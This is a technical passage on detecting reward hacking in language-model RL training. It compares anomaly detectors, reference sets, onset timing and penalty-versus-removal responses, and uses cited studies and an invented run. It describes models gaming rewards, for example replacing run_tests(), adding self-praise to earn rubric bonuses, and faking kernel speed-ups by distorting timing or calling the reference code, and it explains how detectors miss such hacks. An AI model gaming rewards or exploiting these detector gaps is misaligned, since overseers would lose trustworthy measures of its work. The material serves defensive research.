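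The detector flags scores above the 99th percentile of its reference set. A frozen set contains honest episodes from before training, while a refreshed set contains all episodes from the previous ten steps.

| Step | Hacks among 256 | Flags, frozen set | Flags, frozen set, if nobody hacked | Flags, refreshed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2 | 11 | 9 | 4 |
| 50 | 24 | 46 | 24 | 4 |
| 75 | 137 | 161 | 52 | 3 |
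| 100 | 237 | 244 | 95 | 3 |

Around step 25, the refreshed set is the better choice because its four flags include both hacks. By step 50, hacks have raised the refreshed cut-off, as they did with the running percentile discussed earlier, and the detector misses 20 of the 24 hacks. At step 100 it misses 234 of 237, and the number of flags has hardly changed.

The frozen set still catches every hack, but its flags would rise from 9 to 95 even without hacking, because the agent's behaviour had changed. A reviewer could easily attribute the extra flags at step 25 to that ordinary change. They would have to read the flagged episodes at step 50 to learn that about half were hacks.

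In the table, only the cut-off is refreshed. Rebuilding the isolation forest from recent episodes also lowers the scores of the hacks themselves. By step 48 of the invented run, hacks make up 5 percent of the episodes in the previous ten steps. By the earlier calculation, identical hacks then score about the same as the most extreme honest episodes. Rules that use only the current step's returns work for a little longer. The quartile fence fails at about step 62, when a quarter of episodes are hacks. The median rule fails at about step 74, after which it can flag the honest minority, as in the earlier example with six hacks among ten episodes.

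Refreshing the reference set also hides gradual changes, such as the slow drift that the Iowa State detectors missed. A user could keep both sets and compare their flags, or add an episode to the reference set only after someone has read it and judged it honest. The second option requires someone to keep reviewing episodes for as long as the agent keeps changing.

### How much the timing varies

Knowing when to expect hacking would help reviewers. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs of two small models on programming problems, most of them with the run_tests() flaw. They define onset as the first step at which at least half of the episodes are hacks. A detector needs to flag hacking well before onset.

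Onset varied a lot even between runs with the same model, problems and settings. For each of eight training recipes, Deng and colleagues took ten runs, repeatedly split them into two groups of five, and compared the groups' median onsets. The difference averaged 23.5 percent across recipes and was 44.5 percent for the recipe that put the most frequently hacked problems last. One recipe showed no difference, probably because hacking never reached half of the episodes in any of its runs, in which case the final step counts as the onset. Without that recipe, the average is 27 percent. If five earlier runs had a median onset at step 200, another five could easily have one at step 150 or 250.

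A model that hacked more often before training didn't necessarily reach onset sooner. Onset came earlier when the model had more attempts at each problem, and so more chances to find the hack. It was also earlier when training started with the easy problems. Although easier problems help, putting them first leaves the hard ones together at the end, where few correct solutions compete with the hacks.

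Deng and colleagues also built a simulator that learns from ten runs of the smaller model and predicts the median onset for the larger one, with an average error of 11.3 percent. They used it to choose four problem orders, which delayed onset by an average of 96.6 percent compared with four standard orders. The simulator could help a user choose a recipe that leaves more time for detection, though it can't detect a hack itself.

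### Finding the onset from the episodes

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies training in which a language model grades open-ended answers. The researchers added a bonus of 0.5 to the grade whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as praise for itself. An answer that deserves 0.5 can then get the same total as one that deserves 1.0, so a hacked answer doesn't need an extreme score. Since the researchers knew the grade with and without the bonus, they could measure how far the reward had moved from the quality of the answers.

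They trained Qwen3-4B in eight settings, and it learned to exploit the bonus in six. They placed the onset where two measures both passed a threshold: the average bonus per answer, and the share of top-scoring answers with the feature. Twelve combinations of thresholds gave a range of steps, and the most common result became the reference onset. The researchers then asked detectors to find the onset without seeing the bonus:

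| Task and rewarded feature | Reference onset | Range | Agent that compares steps | Monitor that reads steps separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health, friendly closing | 68 | 68–79 | 75 | Missed |
| Health, certain words | 91 | 91–95 | 86 | Missed |
| Instructions, certain words | 116 | 115–161 | 132 | 169 |
| Instructions, three-part format | 301 | 301–443 | 383 | 283 |
| Health, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 454 | Missed |
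| Instructions, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 482 | 332 |

The same model took 68 steps to exploit one feature and 478 to exploit another. In the instruction-following task, it was quickest to exploit the feature that had accompanied good answers most often early in training. If this holds more widely, the hacks that spread fastest may also look most like good work, which would make them harder to catch with a detector of unusual episodes.

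These onsets are also late for anomaly detection. The thresholds for the average bonus were between 0.08 and 0.12, so 16 to 24 percent of the answers were already earning the bonus at onset. An isolation forest built from those answers would give identical hacks a score of roughly 0.55, well below the scores of the most extreme honest answers.

The agent in the fourth column is a language model with analysis tools. It compared answers from early and late in training, so the early ones served as a kind of frozen reference set. Its average error was 20 steps, mostly because of the format run, where the onset was hard to identify. The monitor in the last column read three answers at each of 16 steps and missed half the runs. Giving it the total scores didn't reduce the number of misses.

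This supports comparing episodes with those from the start of training, but the agent worked from complete logs. Someone watching a live run wouldn't have the later answers, so we can't use the agent's error to estimate how quickly it would raise an alarm. We also can't estimate a false alarm rate, because all six runs in the test contained hacking.

### Alarms from implausible scores

GPU-kernel optimisation is a good place to look for implausible scores, because the reward is usually a speed-up with no fixed maximum. METR's staff found hacks by reading runs with anomalously high scores, and Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, describe a similar case from training. Their model learned to distort the timing by creating extra streams, which are separate queues of work on the processor. The measured speed-up was 18-fold, although the computation was no faster. Li and colleagues say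 that detecting such hacks often takes careful human inspection. A sudden large jump in reward also triggers a check in their training procedure.

The false 18-fold speed-up looks suspicious beside the median of 1.42, but some honest speed-ups were far higher. In one problem, the original program multiplied a matrix by a diagonal matrix. The model replaced the full multiplication with a simple rescaling, which made the program 64 times faster. Any threshold low enough to catch the 18-fold speed-up would also flag this one.

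The physical limits of the hardware can provide a better threshold. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from NVIDIA, calculates the shortest possible running time from the number of operations, the amount of data and the hardware's top speed. If a program has to move 4 gigabytes and the memory can move at most 8 terabytes per second, a genuine run takes at least 0.5 milliseconds, so a measured time of 0.1 milliseconds must be wrong. This threshold doesn't depend on other episodes, so it would still work if every episode were a hack. But it misses false speed-ups that stay above the limit. For example, if the original program takes 20 milliseconds, a false 18-fold speed-up gives a time of 1.1 milliseconds.

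Lin and colleagues report that 14.5 percent of the submissions from their optimising agent were flagged for reward hacking. Their test software also analyses the code for known tricks, so this figure doesn't show how many hacks could be caught by looking for impossible running times alone.

Many kernel hacks should produce no extreme score. In *Kevin*, models copied the reference program they were supposed to improve, or wrapped it in code that fell back on it. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six kinds of hack, including calling the existing operation, running a new kernel but ignoring its result, and defining a kernel without ever using it. In all these cases the old code still computes the result, so the speed-up should be close to 1. *Kevin* addressed this by giving zero reward to any answer containing certain standard operations. Such a rule works however common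 the hack is, but someone has to know about the hack to write the rule.

None of these kernel projects or training studies describes a laboratory using an isolation forest, a quartile fence or a MAD rule in production training. Deng and colleagues, citing an August 2026 post from Anthropic, write that hacks and loopholes had begun to outpace efforts to filter or fix them.

### Removing or penalising flagged episodes

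A flag can also change the training itself. The software can remove the flagged episode, so that it has no influence on the model, or keep it and subtract a penalty from its reward. The difference is easiest to see in one group of 16 attempts. As in *Steering RL Training*, an attempt earns 0.5 for correct formatting and 3 more for passing the tests. Suppose 12 attempts fail, four are hacks, and the detector flags three of the four. The table adds up the GRPO weights of the hacks that remain in the group:

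| Response to a flag | Total weight of the hacks |
|---|---|
| None | 6.9 |
| Remove the episode | 3.5 |
| Subtract 3 | 3.1 |
| Subtract 4 | 0 |
| Subtract 5 | −2.0 |

Removing flagged solutions reduces the pressure towards hacking but can't reverse it, because a missed hack still earns full marks and stands out even more in the smaller group. A large enough penalty can reverse it. When the alternative is failure, the penalty has to exceed 3 divided by the recall, so it must be above 4 at a recall of 75 percent and above 5 at 60 percent. The penalty also applies to honest solutions flagged by mistake. With a penalty of 5 and a false positive rate of 10 percent, the average reward for a correct solution drops from 3.5 to 3.

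*Steering RL Training* compared the two responses, penalties and removal, using three runs per method and a penalty of 3. With a perfect detector, hacking stayed near zero under penalties and reached 0.9 percent under removal. Removal left in correct solutions that also replaced run_tests(), and these seem to have led the model to keep replacing it. With a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, none of the penalty runs ended in hacking, but one of the three removal runs did. With a language model as the judge, two of the three removal runs ended in hacking.

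Penalties could also fail. In one run, a simulated detector was right 90 percent of the time, so hacks still earned an average of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8, more than the 0.5 for an honest failure. Removal failed in another run when the detector removed more than half of the episodes and the hacks it missed dominated the rest. Across the benchmark, hacking rose above 20 percent in four removal runs and one penalty run. But at equal detector accuracy, models trained with removal solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than models trained with penalties, probably because penalties also discouraged honest code.

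Three runs per method is a small sample. Wong and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times and came to a different recommendation. They recommend removal with probes, although it didn't prevent every hack, and found no benefit from removal with judges. Most of their runs with ordinary penalties from a probe or a judge still ended in hacking. Small penalties and detectors with low recall failed to stop it, as the weights in the table would suggest. With the strongest penalties, 40 percent of runs in one setup deteriorated until the model gave only wrong answers. Training against a detector can also weaken it, so its accuracy beforehand may not last. Wong and colleagues favour a cut-off with high recall, even if it causes more false alarms.

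That advice is riskier for an isolation forest, which neither study tested. Its false alarms are mainly unusual honest work, such as the 64-fold speed-up. Penalizing that episode would discourage such work, while removing it would only take away one good example. In the invented run, about half of the episodes that the frozen detector flagged at step 50 were honest, and many of those stood out only because the agent had improved.
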